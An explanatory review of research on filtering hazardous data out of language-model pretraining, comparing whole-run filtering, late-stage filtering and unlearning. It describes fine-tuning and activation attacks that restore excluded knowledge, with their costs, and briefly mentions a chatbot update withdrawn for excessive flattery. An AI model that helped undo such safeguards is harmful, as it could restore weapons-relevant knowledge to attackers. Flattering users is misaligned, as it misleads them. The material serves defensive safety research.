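# When hazardous data is excluded from a language model's training, and how durable the exclusion is

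## The stages of training and the points at which data can be excluded

A large language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and in doing so it absorbs much of what they contain. Some of that knowledge could help a person do serious harm, for instance with a biological weapon. Developers can train the finished model to refuse dangerous requests, screen what users type and what the model answers, try to erase the knowledge after training, or leave the worrying documents out of the collection. Leaving them out is called pretraining data filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that most leading developers do some of it, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found none that had published exactly what it removed or how well the removal worked.

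Training happens in stages, each with its own data, so a developer who wants to exclude something also has to decide when.

### One training run from start to finish

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, described their training run in unusual detail. Their model is small, with 6.9 billion weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and they did not try to compete with the best models of its size.

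Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve that prediction. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained a model on 500 billion tokens from about 410 million English-language web documents, which made up 91 per cent of all the tokens used in its training. A whole run took about five days on 128 graphics processors. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

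Annealing, which many developers call mid-training, took up the remaining 50 billion tokens. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on different data, and the developers reset the learning rate (the size of each nudge) and then let it fall to zero. Half of the annealing mix was web text the model had not yet seen. About 30 per cent was academic, mostly research papers plus Wikipedia, and about 20 per cent was questions, answers and instructions. O'Brien and colleagues included more science than is usual because they wanted their unfiltered model to do well on a test of hazardous biology, so that filtering would have an effect they could measure.

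Other developers divide their tokens among the stages very differently. *Olmo 3* (2025), a model released together with its data, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 100 billion for mid-training, and another 50 or 100 billion to adapt the model to long documents, so mid-training was under 2 per cent of the total. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists Meta's largest Llama 3 model with 15.6 trillion tokens for pretraining, 800 billion for longer documents, and only 40 million for the final decay of the learning rate. A developer who reports having filtered "the annealing data" may therefore mean a tenth of the run or far less than 1 per cent of it.

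The model is now a base model, which continues text fluently but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. One possible next stage is continued pretraining, in which a developer keeps training the model on next-token prediction with a new corpus, such as legal or medical text. Tu and colleagues distinguish this from annealing because annealing keeps some of the original data mix and starts at pretraining's final learning rate, whereas continued pretraining disregards both and can reduce the model's general ability. O'Brien and colleagues' training run has no such stage, but continued pretraining is the usual way for an outside company to adapt a model it has downloaded.

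Post-training changes the training objective. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then reward some responses and penalise others, until it follows instructions and declines certain requests. O'Brien and colleagues left this stage out because their tests use single questions and do not need a fluent chatbot. Rathi and Radford describe post-training as drawing out, in usable form, capabilities the model already gained in pretraining. If they are right, a model that learns to refuse in post-training still has the underlying knowledge, which is the main reason to look at the earlier stages.

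### What counts as hazardous, and why studies use stand-ins

Hazardous data here means text that teaches knowledge useful for serious harm. The boundary is hard to draw because some of that knowledge, such as virology, also helps people make vaccines. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) sorts knowledge into three levels: general science that a model should keep, expert knowledge with both good and bad uses, and recipes for weapons. Its test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover only the middle level, including precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous material, because a public test of the dangerous material itself would be a hazard. Li and colleagues had at least two experts check each question and removed anything sensitive or under export control.

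A model with a low score on such a test probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. The multiple-choice format also has flaws. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the biology questions, compared with 25 per cent for blind guessing, and that three other models could all answer nearly a third of the questions without seeing the question text. The team removed those questions, which left 868.

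Dual-use biology capabilities can only be measured in a fairly capable model. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, which were too small to show real dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They tried to make the models bad at medicine while keeping them good at biology, reasoning that the two are about as entangled as dangerous and harmless science. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) adopted the same pairing in *DETER*, for models of up to about a billion weights.

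*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studies models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Developers usually publish the weights of such models, which could be misused to help design new pathogens. The excluded data are viral proteins, in nested sets that range from all viral proteins and their close relatives down to the proteins of viruses that infect humans. This is the least artificial of the stand-ins, since the developers of at least two published biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, have left out viral data as a safeguard.

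None of these experiments used the material that a developer would worry about. Extending their results from medicine or textbook virology to weapons knowledge is an inference, and exclusion could work better or worse there. Dangerous text may be rarer and so easier to exclude, or it may be so close to ordinary science that a model can piece it together from what remains.

### How a filter works

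Reading hundreds of millions of documents with a strong language model would be very expensive, so filters start with a crude check. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 research papers that experts had labelled as proxy material, and kept 6,178 terms that seldom occur elsewhere. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training data. More than 90 per cent of documents pass this check, which takes very little compute because it is a simple string search.

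The keyword list caught 98 per cent of the proxy documents in a labelled test set, but when that set included ordinary web pages, fewer than half of the documents it flagged were proxy material. The second step is therefore a classifier, a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on some 198,000 labelled documents to score how likely a text is to be hazardous. It reads only the documents that the keyword list has flagged, and the developer sets the score above which a document is removed. At a very cautious setting the classifier removed about 5 per cent of the annealing documents, and at a more permissive one 2 per cent. Skipping the classifier and removing every document with two listed terms removed 9 per cent. Building and running the whole pipeline took less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the model.

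By a rough estimate from the published percentages, the keyword list alone flagged about 34 million documents in the pretraining data and 8 million in the annealing data. Adding the permissive classifier reduces these figures to roughly 3.9 million and 1.8 million. A filter applied only to the annealing data would therefore have left between two thirds and four fifths of the flagged documents in the run. Document counts probably understate the weight of the annealing share, which has a high proportion of research papers.

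Filters can also exclude parts of a document. Rathi and Radford label individual tokens, so they can exclude one medical paragraph from a biology article and keep the rest. The medical tokens either stay in the text but the model isn't trained to predict them, or they are replaced with a placeholder. For the same reduction in medical ability, this reduced biology ability less than removing whole documents did.

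### Fine-tuning attacks and durability

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller body of text. Thousands of organisations use it to adapt models to their own work. In a fine-tuning attack, someone who holds the weights fine-tunes the model on the excluded subject to bring the knowledge back. Durability, or tamper resistance, is how much of this training it takes to restore the knowledge.

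Researchers measure the durability of exclusion in different ways. Glarou and Jaggi count the tokens of medical text a model needs before it predicts such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size, a level called the recovery threshold. Maiwald and colleagues use the same kind of threshold but report the computation needed to reach it as the dollar cost of renting chips. O'Brien and colleagues fixed the attack in advance, at up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and found that the filtered models were still behind the unfiltered one at the end. Their figure is a lower bound for that attack only, and a better attacker might need less. It is also disputed whether slow recovery shows that knowledge is missing. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that rewriting an unfiltered model's weights without changing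 its outputs made it slower to recover than a filtered one.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that an attacker can undo any safeguard with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a developer can at most make the work onerous. The group behind the models concedes the same in the blog post EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, and hopes to stop attackers who are short of data. Computing power is a weak barrier at this scale. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attack like the one on the 6.9-billion-weight model costs less than 100 dollars if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that good text is hard to get, and that the harmless proxy datasets and questions alone cost more than 200,000 dollars to make. They don't establish how much data a real attacker would need, or how good it would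 have to be.

This matters most for open-weight models, which anybody can download. A company that keeps its weights private can screen requests, watch for abuse and withdraw a bad model, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it rolled back an update to GPT-4o that had become excessively flattering. It could not have done so with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published. Casper and colleagues note that users can modify a downloaded model, that no one can monitor what they do with it, and that no one can recall the copies. Users can also easily switch off any screening software that comes with the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the burden shifts to measures taken before release, and that the remaining risk depends largely on whether safeguards survive further training. Some companies let customers fine-tune private models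 through an online service, so keeping weights private does not remove the problem altogether, but the company can still refuse a fine-tuning job.

### The four choices

Whole-run filtering excludes hazardous data from every stage of pretraining, including annealing. The only hazardous data left is what the filter misses, so there should be little hazardous knowledge for an attacker to recover.

Late-stage filtering excludes hazardous data only from annealing or continued pretraining, after the model has already trained on unfiltered data. This might work if the last data a model trains on has a disproportionate effect, or if the model forgets what it learned early. O'Brien and colleagues released models with every combination of stronger and weaker filters across early and late training, but none trained on unfiltered data first and filtered data later, so their results do not settle whether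 this works.

Besides leaving text out, developers can suppress what a model learns during training. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical fifth of their corpus. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, changing the weights so that the model became worse at predicting them. These reversed steps work against any medical knowledge the model picks up from the remaining text.

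Post-hoc removal, or unlearning, edits a fully trained model. One common method trains the model further to push its internal response to hazardous text towards random noise while keeping its response to other text the same. Unlearning takes by far the least compute of the options, but a short fine-tuning attack tends to reverse it.

Cost makes the choice hard. Filtering is cheap, but it has to happen before the model reads the data. A developer that already has an unfiltered base model can therefore get whole-run filtering only by training a new one, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Late-stage filtering and post-hoc removal could save that money by reusing the existing model. Suppression does not, at least in the form that Glarou and Jaggi tested, because they trained every model on filtered text from the beginning, even when they delayed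 the first reversed step until 60 per cent of the way through training.

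## How to compare stages of exclusion fairly

Late-stage filtering and post-hoc removal cost less than filtering the whole training run, but for an open-weight model they make sense only if they are nearly as hard for attackers to undo. Researchers can test this directly by training several versions of one model with the same architecture, number of tokens and learning-rate schedule, varying only when each version sees hazardous data. They then run the same fine-tuning attack on every version.

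### Five models and one attack

| Model | First part of training | Last part of training | Afterwards | Choice it represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never exposed | Clean | Clean | – | Whole-run filtering |
| Early only | Hazardous data present | Clean | – | Late-stage filtering |
| Late only | Clean | Hazardous data present | – | Filtered web text, unfiltered annealing mix |
| Throughout | Hazardous data present | Hazardous data present | – | No filtering |
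| Throughout, then removal | Hazardous data present | Hazardous data present | Unlearning | Post-hoc removal |

For a developer considering late-stage filtering, the key comparison is between the early-only model and the never-exposed one. If the attack restores the knowledge equally fast in both, the early exposure left nothing that this attack could use. A developer could accidentally produce a late-only model by carefully filtering its web text and then annealing on unchecked research papers.

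Nobody appears to have trained all five together. O'Brien and colleagues did not train the early-only and late-only models. The closest to those two are in *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built to study memorisation. Six of them, each with 1 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, had material inserted only in the first half of training, only in the second half, or only in one quarter. The material covers copyrighted text, private information and leaked test questions, and a model that can recite such passages has not necessarily learned a subject. Insertion has an advantage over filtering in experiments because the experimenters know exactly what they added, whereas a "never-exposed" model made by filtering web text is still trained on whatever the filter missed.

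The removal row requires a model trained on unfiltered data. Glarou and Jaggi compared unlearning with filtering, but they applied unlearning to a model already trained on filtered text, so their result cannot be used in that row.

The gaps probably exist because training takes so much compute. One of O'Brien and colleagues' training runs took about 15,600 GPU hours. However, the models being compared can share pretraining. With that team's split of 500 billion pretraining tokens and 50 billion annealing tokens, an experimenter could pretrain one model on clean text and one on unfiltered text, then anneal one copy of each with hazardous data and another without it. That would take 1.2 trillion tokens of training, compared with 2.2 trillion for four separate runs.

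### Separating timing from dose

A model exposed to hazardous data only in pretraining usually gets more of it than one exposed only in annealing. The earlier estimate for O'Brien and colleagues' corpus was roughly two to four times as many documents. If the model exposed in pretraining then recovers quickly, the cause could be the timing or the larger amount of hazardous data.

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, met this problem while studying how to make a wanted skill last. They mixed some text about music into the pretraining of a model with 135 million weights, trained it further on music until it stopped improving, and then fine-tuned it on chemistry. Models with more early exposure forgot less about music, but they had also read more music text in total. In a second experiment, every model read the music text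 once, and the models differed in how much of it they read during pretraining rather than afterwards. Early exposure still reduced forgetting, even though the models that had read more of it early were worse at music just before the chemistry training. If hazardous knowledge behaves the same way, this counts against late-stage filtering, although Feng and colleagues measured how well a skill survives, not how fast a lost one returns.

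To compare the five models, the experimenter picks a fixed set of hazardous documents, shows each exposed model every document the same number of times, and fills the gaps left by excluded documents with neutral text. Every exposed model then sees the same number of hazardous tokens, but their concentration depends on the length of the exposure window, since a billion hazardous tokens are 0.2 per cent of 500 billion and 2 per cent of 50 billion. Exposure windows of equal length, like *Hubble*'s halves and quarters, keep both the count and the concentration equal. The model exposed throughout training can match the others on count or concentration but not both, so it needs two versions.

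The learning rate also differs between stages. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched them to another. They did not lower the learning rate late in training, as is usual, because tiny final updates might fail to erase early traces that larger updates would remove. Developers do lower the rate, so the main experiment should too, with a constant-rate run as a check.

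The same question arises when researchers vary the start of any intervention, including safety training, which Sam and colleagues studied. Glarou and Jaggi handled it for suppression by fitting the same number of reversed steps into whatever training remained.

A developer also needs the uncorrected comparison, because a filter that starts late lets more hazardous text through and the attacker benefits from all of it. The dose-matched comparison shows whether the result would hold for a corpus with a different amount of hazardous text in its early part.

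### When knowledge counts as restored

Glarou and Jaggi, Maiwald and colleagues, and Rathi and Radford use an unfiltered model as their recovery threshold, but that model may itself have little knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 43 per cent on their repaired biology test, while published models of roughly similar size scored between 52 and 65 per cent. An attacker who raised a filtered model's score to 43 per cent would have restored only the knowledge of a rather weak model.

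The threshold also depends on what the experimenters measure. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, suppression still left a gap on medical questions after the models had caught up at predicting medical text. In one of Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, recovering one group of viruses took about three times as much computation as recovering another.

A fixed accuracy threshold, such as 70 per cent, allows comparisons across model sizes. But the number is arbitrary, and a small model may never reach it. Whichever threshold is used, deciding whether early exposure had a lasting effect also requires the learning curve of a control model that was never exposed.

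In an invented example, an early-only model and a never-exposed model both score 27 per cent on a four-option test, barely above guessing, while an unfiltered model scores 45 per cent. An attacker fine-tunes the first two on the same text, and the experimenters test them at intervals.

| Fine-tuning tokens (millions, invented) | Never exposed | Early only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% |
| 10 | 29% | 35% |
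| 20 | 32% | 39% |
| 40 | 37% | 43% |
| 80 | 43% | 47% |
| 160 | 47% | 49% |

The never-exposed model passes 45 per cent somewhere between 80 and 160 million tokens. Drawing a straight line between those two tests puts the crossing at 80 + (45 − 43) ÷ (47 − 43) × 80 = 120 million. The early-only model crosses halfway between 40 and 80 million, at 60 million. Relearning savings are the share of the work that early exposure spares the attacker:

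savings = 1 − (tokens for the exposed model ÷ tokens for the never-exposed model) = 1 − 60 ÷ 120 = 50 per cent.

In this example, late-stage filtering is half as durable as whole-run filtering, though the two models looked identical on release. The ratio depends on the accuracy threshold. At a threshold of 35 per cent, the late-stage model crosses at 10 million tokens and the whole-run model at 32 million, so the late-stage model needs 69 per cent fewer tokens. An experimenter who looked only at the last row would see a gap of two points and might call the methods equivalent.

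The measure goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus, the psychologist who found that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. Plantinga and colleagues applied it to models trained on German and then on French until they had lost their German. They retrained the models on German, tested them every 100 steps and interpolated as above. The models reached 70 per cent accuracy in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than models previously trained only on French, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 12.3 to 16.2.

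Plantinga and colleagues also trained a second control on English and then French, to test whether any early language would have helped. Against that control the savings were 12.8 per cent, so most of the benefit came from German itself. The equivalent control for hazardous data is a model trained on harmless biology at the point where the early-only model is trained on hazardous biology. Without it, an experimenter could mistake a general head start in biology for a trace of the excluded material. Experimenters also need repeated runs to confirm small savings. Plantinga and colleagues trained at least three models per condition, whereas Glarou and Jaggi, and Maiwald and colleagues, who had far more to train, pretrained each model once.

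### The unit of cost

Percentage savings compare two models of the same size under the same attack, so they are the same whether the experimenter counts steps or tokens. But a 50% saving is trivial if the attack needs very little training, and any statement about how much training it needs requires a unit.

The number of training steps is the least informative measure of an attack's size, because a step can process one example or a hundred. O'Brien and colleagues tabulated earlier attacks on biology safeguards, and the attack with the most steps processed only about a twentieth as many examples as another attack that took a sixth as many steps.

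Measuring an attack in tokens, as a share of pretraining or in computation can give opposite trends in durability. Glarou and Jaggi's smallest filtered model, with 113 million weights, needed 0.13 million tokens of medical text to match its unfiltered counterpart, and their largest, with 1.03 billion, needed 0.10 million. Measured in tokens, filtering became about a quarter less durable as the models grew. Pretraining used about 20 tokens per weight, so it was longer for the larger model, and the medical text needed fell roughly twelvefold as a share of pretraining. But a larger model also needs more computation per token. If that rises in proportion to the number of weights, the computation needed for the attack increased about sevenfold.

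This helps explain why studies disagree about whether filtering holds up better in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that larger models recover with a smaller share of their pretraining compute. Maiwald and colleagues found that the share grows with model size, but they gave every model the same number of pretraining tokens. They report computation instead of tokens because their 3-billion-weight model uses 4.1 times as much computation per token as their 650-million-weight model. Dollar figures are easier to grasp, but they depend on rental prices and on how efficiently the attacker uses the chips.

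None of these units measures how much distinct text the attacker needs. O'Brien and colleagues' attack went through its documents twice, so about half of its 305 million tokens were repeats. If good text is the scarce resource, as they argue, studies should report the amount of distinct text as well as the computation.

### What the test measures

Shortcuts in the WMDP biology questions distort comparisons because a filtered model can still use them. On the 405 questions that O'Brien and colleagues removed for this reason, their unfiltered model scored 73 per cent and a filtered model scored 49 per cent, about twice the rate of blind guessing. Someone who mistook the 49 per cent for a measure of knowledge would conclude that the filter had let through a lot of hazardous data.

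The first repaired version, which leaves out those questions, is still multiple-choice. The second, which has 1,076 questions, never shows the model the options, so the experimenters dropped questions that only make sense with the options in view, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer. They measure the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjust for length, and take the most probable answer as the model's choice. The same filtered model scored 35 per cent on the first version and 24 per cent, which is chance, on the second.

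O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, hoping to suppress any remaining knowledge, but scores on the biology tests often rose. They suspect the models had become familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better. A fine-tuning attack could raise scores in the same way, so a comparison needs results from both repaired versions of the tests before and after the attack. Filtering might also have deprived models of practice at answering multiple-choice questions. To check, the team trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, with flagged biology removed. Both gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed the same.

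The result of an attack also depends on how closely the attacker's text matches the test questions. O'Brien and colleagues' attack text includes papers that the test's designers used to write the questions, so the attack measures how quickly a model learns the material from a good source. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, test whether the knowledge is still in the weights. They unlearn a set of facts, fine-tune the model on 80 per cent of them and test it on the other 20 per cent, chosen to overlap as little as possible with the rest. If the model's score on those untrained facts recovers, that suggests the knowledge was still in the weights.

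Their results on computer-security questions are a real counterpart to the invented example. The model scored 27 per cent after one unlearning method and 26 per cent after a modified version of it. After the attack, it scored 56 per cent with the original method, nearly the 58 per cent it scored before unlearning, and 32 per cent with the modified version.

### Matching general ability

A method can lower a model's score on hazardous questions by damaging its general ability. One method tested by Xiao and colleagues cut the biology score from 64 to 27 per cent, but it also cut the score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, from 65 to 46 per cent. Comparing only the biology scores of that model and a carefully filtered one would count the general damage as successful exclusion.

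Researchers usually adjust the strength of each method until general ability is about equal, and then compare durability. Glarou and Jaggi did this for suppression and token filtering, measuring general ability by the models' loss (their average prediction error) on ordinary text. O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on 550 billion tokens. In one version of their filter, they replaced the removed annealing documents with ones that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared. This kept the proportion of science similar. Otherwise, a filtered model might do worse at biology simply because it was trained on less science.

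General ability also needs measuring after the attack, because an attacker wants a model that still works. Maiwald and colleagues found that restoring the viral knowledge made their models slightly worse on other proteins, though the loss was at least ten times smaller than the gain.

### More than one attack

O'Brien and colleagues averaged the results of four fine-tuning runs of two kinds. Rathi and Radford chose the fastest attack for each model separately, as did Glarou and Jaggi. This is fairer, because an attack tuned on one model may work poorly on another and make that model look more durable than it is.

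Stopping an attack too soon has the same effect. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) applied six defences meant to keep models refusing harmful requests to each of four models, then ran the same attack for longer than usual at three learning rates. It measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points in each run. All 72 defended models ended more harmful than they began, and on one model at the highest learning rate the defences made almost no difference by the end. In several runs, though, harmfulness returned only as general ability fell, and a harmfulness score alone would not have shown this. These defences protect a model's refusals, so the results don't show that excluded knowledge returns the same way, but they show how much a defence's apparent success can depend on when the attack stops.

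Attacks also differ in kind. *TamperBench* (2026) warns that testing only the model as released can give too favourable a picture, and tests safeguards against fine-tuning on harmful, harmless and mixed data and against direct changes to a model's internal activations. For the five models, a reasonable minimum would be harmless fine-tuning, a short attack and a long one, each repeated with different random seeds. Zloczower and colleagues also point to a check from research on fooling image classifiers, which doubles the length of the attack to see whether the result changes. If it does, the first attack was too weak to measure durability.

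## Excluding hazardous data from the whole run

Whole-run filtering has withstood fine-tuning attacks better than the safeguards researchers add after training. It is far less clear how much fine-tuning is needed to undo the filtering. Published estimates range from about 0.0005 per cent to about 0.4 per cent of the number of tokens used in pretraining, and even the attack at the top of that range cost less than 80 dollars.

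### Dual-use biology in a 6.9-billion-weight model

O'Brien and colleagues compared filters of different strictness on otherwise identical training runs. The strong filter used only the keyword list, which removed 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.4 per cent of the annealing documents. The weak filter treated the pretraining data the same way but added the classifier for the annealing data, so it removed only about half as many documents there.

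| Filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

With the options hidden, both filtered models scored at or near chance (25 per cent). The strong filter removed more annealing documents than the weak one, which lowered the model's score on that test by about two points but made no difference on the multiple-choice test. Both models kept their general ability. The weakly filtered model's higher average on general ability comes mostly from a single test, predicting the last word of a passage, and is probably noise.

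For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This post-training method trains small add-on modules to turn the model's internal response to hazardous text away from its original direction while leaving its response to other text alone. Before any attack, the two approaches did about equally well, with circuit breaking scoring slightly lower on multiple choice and filtering scoring slightly lower when the options were hidden.

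The team estimated that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning on the excluded subject as the circuit-broken models did. The attack ran for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text and took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Earlier safeguards had mostly failed within several hundred steps.

Circuit breaking also failed without an attack. After the same amount of fine-tuning on general encyclopaedia text, the circuit-broken models rapidly regained their biology scores, while the filtered models' scores did not move. Anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model for a harmless purpose could therefore disable such a safeguard by accident. The likely reason is that circuit breaking leaves the knowledge in the weights and only blocks access to it, so a sizeable change to the weights can restore access, whereas filtering does not rely on a block.

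One kind of attack that made headway against filtering adds a small, optimised disturbance to the model's internal activations without changing the weights. It raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions surprisingly far, and the best version of circuit breaking resisted it better. The attack failed when the answer options were hidden. The team suspects that it had taught the models general tricks for choosing among four answers.

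Filtering seems to do much less about behaviour, such as a willingness to write abuse or to go along with a harmful request, than about knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two models of 1.7 billion weights from another group, one of which had trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and it was much easier to corrupt by putting examples of bad behaviour in the prompt. The team hypothesises that precise facts come from a small number of documents, which a filter can catch, whereas an attitude or a style doesn't depend on any particular document. The models they tested this on were small.

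### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even when only a few sentences are hazardous. In Rathi and Radford's corpus of educational web pages, about 77 per cent of documents contained some medical text, and 37 per cent were more than a tenth medical. Their document classifier flagged 18 per cent of documents, and only about half of the tokens in those were medical. Removing the flagged documents therefore discards a lot of non-medical text. It also leaves in documents that are more than a tenth medical, which make up at least 19 per cent of the original documents.

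They express the effect of filtering as an equivalent reduction in training computation. Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights. When they replaced the medical tokens in its training data with placeholders, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The loss from both methods grew with model size, because unfiltered models improved faster at medicine than filtered ones.

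The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical examination questions, did slightly worse in biology, and showed no measurable loss in other subjects. Another language model graded written answers to health questions. It rated the token-filtered models' answers three to four times lower for coherence than the unfiltered model's, and lower still for correctness. Some answers repeated a single phrase many times, while others read smoothly but were false. One model attributed botulism in adults to bullying, peer pressure and social media. The document-filtered model recognised botulism as a food-borne illness but confused its cause with those of other kinds of food poisoning.

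A model trained without medical data can still learn to refuse medical questions, but in one experiment this depended on how the data was filtered. Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered model, which saw placeholders in place of medical tokens, refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think refusal is easier to learn after token filtering because the model only has to tell familiar material from unfamiliar, not judge what is harmful.

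The 7,000-fold handicap does not carry over to a fine-tuning attack. At 1.8 billion weights, the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up with the unfiltered model as a model treated with unlearning did. Models trained with token filtering needed 3 times as many when the medical words were left in the text, and 13 times as many when placeholders replaced them. O'Brien and colleagues found document filtering more than ten times as durable as post-training safeguards, but in this study it was only slightly more durable than unlearning. The two teams studied different subjects, compared filtering with different safeguards and tested recovery differently.

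As the models grew, an attacker had to repeat a smaller share of pretraining. This share fell faster for unlearning than for filtering, so filtering's advantage over unlearning widened.

### Viral proteins

Maiwald and colleagues covered the widest range of sizes, with protein models from 8 million to 3 billion weights, each trained on about 315 billion tokens. They chose which sequences to leave out using a public taxonomy of organisms rather than a classifier, so their filter should make few mistakes. The broadest version of the filter removed viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8 per cent of all sequences. A narrower version removed only the viral proteins, 0.9 per cent.

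The damage from filtering grew with each step up in model size. In one test, a model ranks mutations by how well the altered protein should still work, and the researchers correlate its ranking with laboratory measurements. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models and by 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. On all other proteins, it rose by 0.23 for both groups. At 8 million weights, filtering made no measurable difference on this test, presumably because a model that small learns little about viral proteins even when its training data includes them.

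The rise in prediction error was very uneven across viral families. At the largest size, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for more than three quarters of it. They are also the family that the unfiltered models predicted best. Filtering can only remove an ability that the model would otherwise have had, and the unfiltered models had little ability to predict many viral families.

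The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out. The 3-billion-weight model caught up with its unfiltered counterpart after the equivalent of 12 to 20 hours on one rented H100 graphics processor, which costs 47 to 79 dollars. Catching up costs about 15 dollars for a model with 650 million weights and less than a dollar for one with 35 million or fewer.

Maiwald and colleagues point out that a cost that rises with size could become a real obstacle for much larger models. Judging by the two largest sizes, the cost seems to rise roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Although this is a long extrapolation from two points, a protein model a hundred times larger would cost about 5,000 to 8,000 dollars to restore if the trend continued. That might deter a hobbyist but not an organised group.

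### The costs as shares of pretraining

The attacks are easier to compare as shares of each model's pretraining tokens. In the table, the medical figures come from Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models, the biology figure from O'Brien and colleagues, and the protein figures from Maiwald and colleagues. The medical pretraining total assumes 20 tokens per weight, as Glarou and Jaggi specify, and the protein token counts follow from the reported computation. The table omits Rathi and Radford's figures above because they compare methods with one another.

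| Excluded subject and model | What counts as recovery | Fine-tuning tokens | Pretraining tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 1.03 billion weights, document filter | Predicts medical text as well as the unfiltered model | 0.10 million | 21 billion | 0.0005% |
| Medicine, 1.03 billion weights, token filter | Same | 0.23 million | 21 billion | 0.001% |
| Dual-use biology, 6.9 billion weights | Answers biology questions as well as the unfiltered model | More than 305 million | 550 billion | More than 0.055% |
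| Viral proteins, 3 billion weights | Predicts the effects of mutations as well as the unfiltered model | 260–390 million | 315 billion | 0.08–0.12% |
| Viral proteins, 3 billion weights | Predicts viral sequences as well as the unfiltered model | 790–1,310 million | 315 billion | 0.25–0.42% |

The biology figure is a lower bound, but it is more than a hundred times the share for medicine, and the largest protein figure is 500 to 800 times that share. The range is wider in raw tokens, from a hundred thousand to about a billion.

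### Why the estimates differ

Model size makes the discrepancy between language models harder to explain. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models needed about the same number of tokens to recover at every size. If that pattern held up to 6.9 billion weights, the biology models should have recovered after roughly a hundred thousand tokens, but they had not recovered after 305 million. In protein models, by contrast, the share of pretraining needed to recover the slowest group of viruses rises from about 0.1 per cent at 150 million weights to about 0.3 per cent at 650 million, and the range at 3 billion overlaps the one at 650 million. The two trends are not directly comparable because only the protein models had a fixed pretraining budget.

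The length of pretraining may matter more than model size. Glarou and Jaggi's models saw about 20 tokens per weight, O'Brien and colleagues' about 80, and the largest protein model about 105. Maiwald and colleagues tested their 650-million-weight models at intervals during pretraining. From the first test to the last, the unfiltered model's lead over the most heavily filtered one in predicting viral proteins grew from 0.058 to 0.147 nats (a logarithmic unit of prediction error). An unfiltered model that trains for longer learns more of the excluded subject, so an attacker has more to restore in the filtered one. This explanation fits the order of the three studies, but a lead two and a half times as large is unlikely to account for a hundredfold difference in the effort an attacker needs.

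Leaky filters certainly contribute. Glarou and Jaggi removed whole documents from the same kind of educational corpus in which Rathi and Radford found so much medical text outside the flagged pages. Models can learn a surprising amount from scraps. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from the occasional phrases in them. Comparing document filtering with token filtering gives an idea of how much leaks matter. In Glarou and Jaggi's study, token filtering took 2.2 times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering, at around a billion weights. In Rathi and Radford's, it took nearly 9 times as much at 1.8 billion. The protein filter probably leaks least, and the protein models have the largest share in the table. Leaks could therefore explain a factor of up to about ten. They explain the biology result less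 well, because O'Brien and colleagues also removed whole documents, though they set their keyword rule to err on the side of removing too much.

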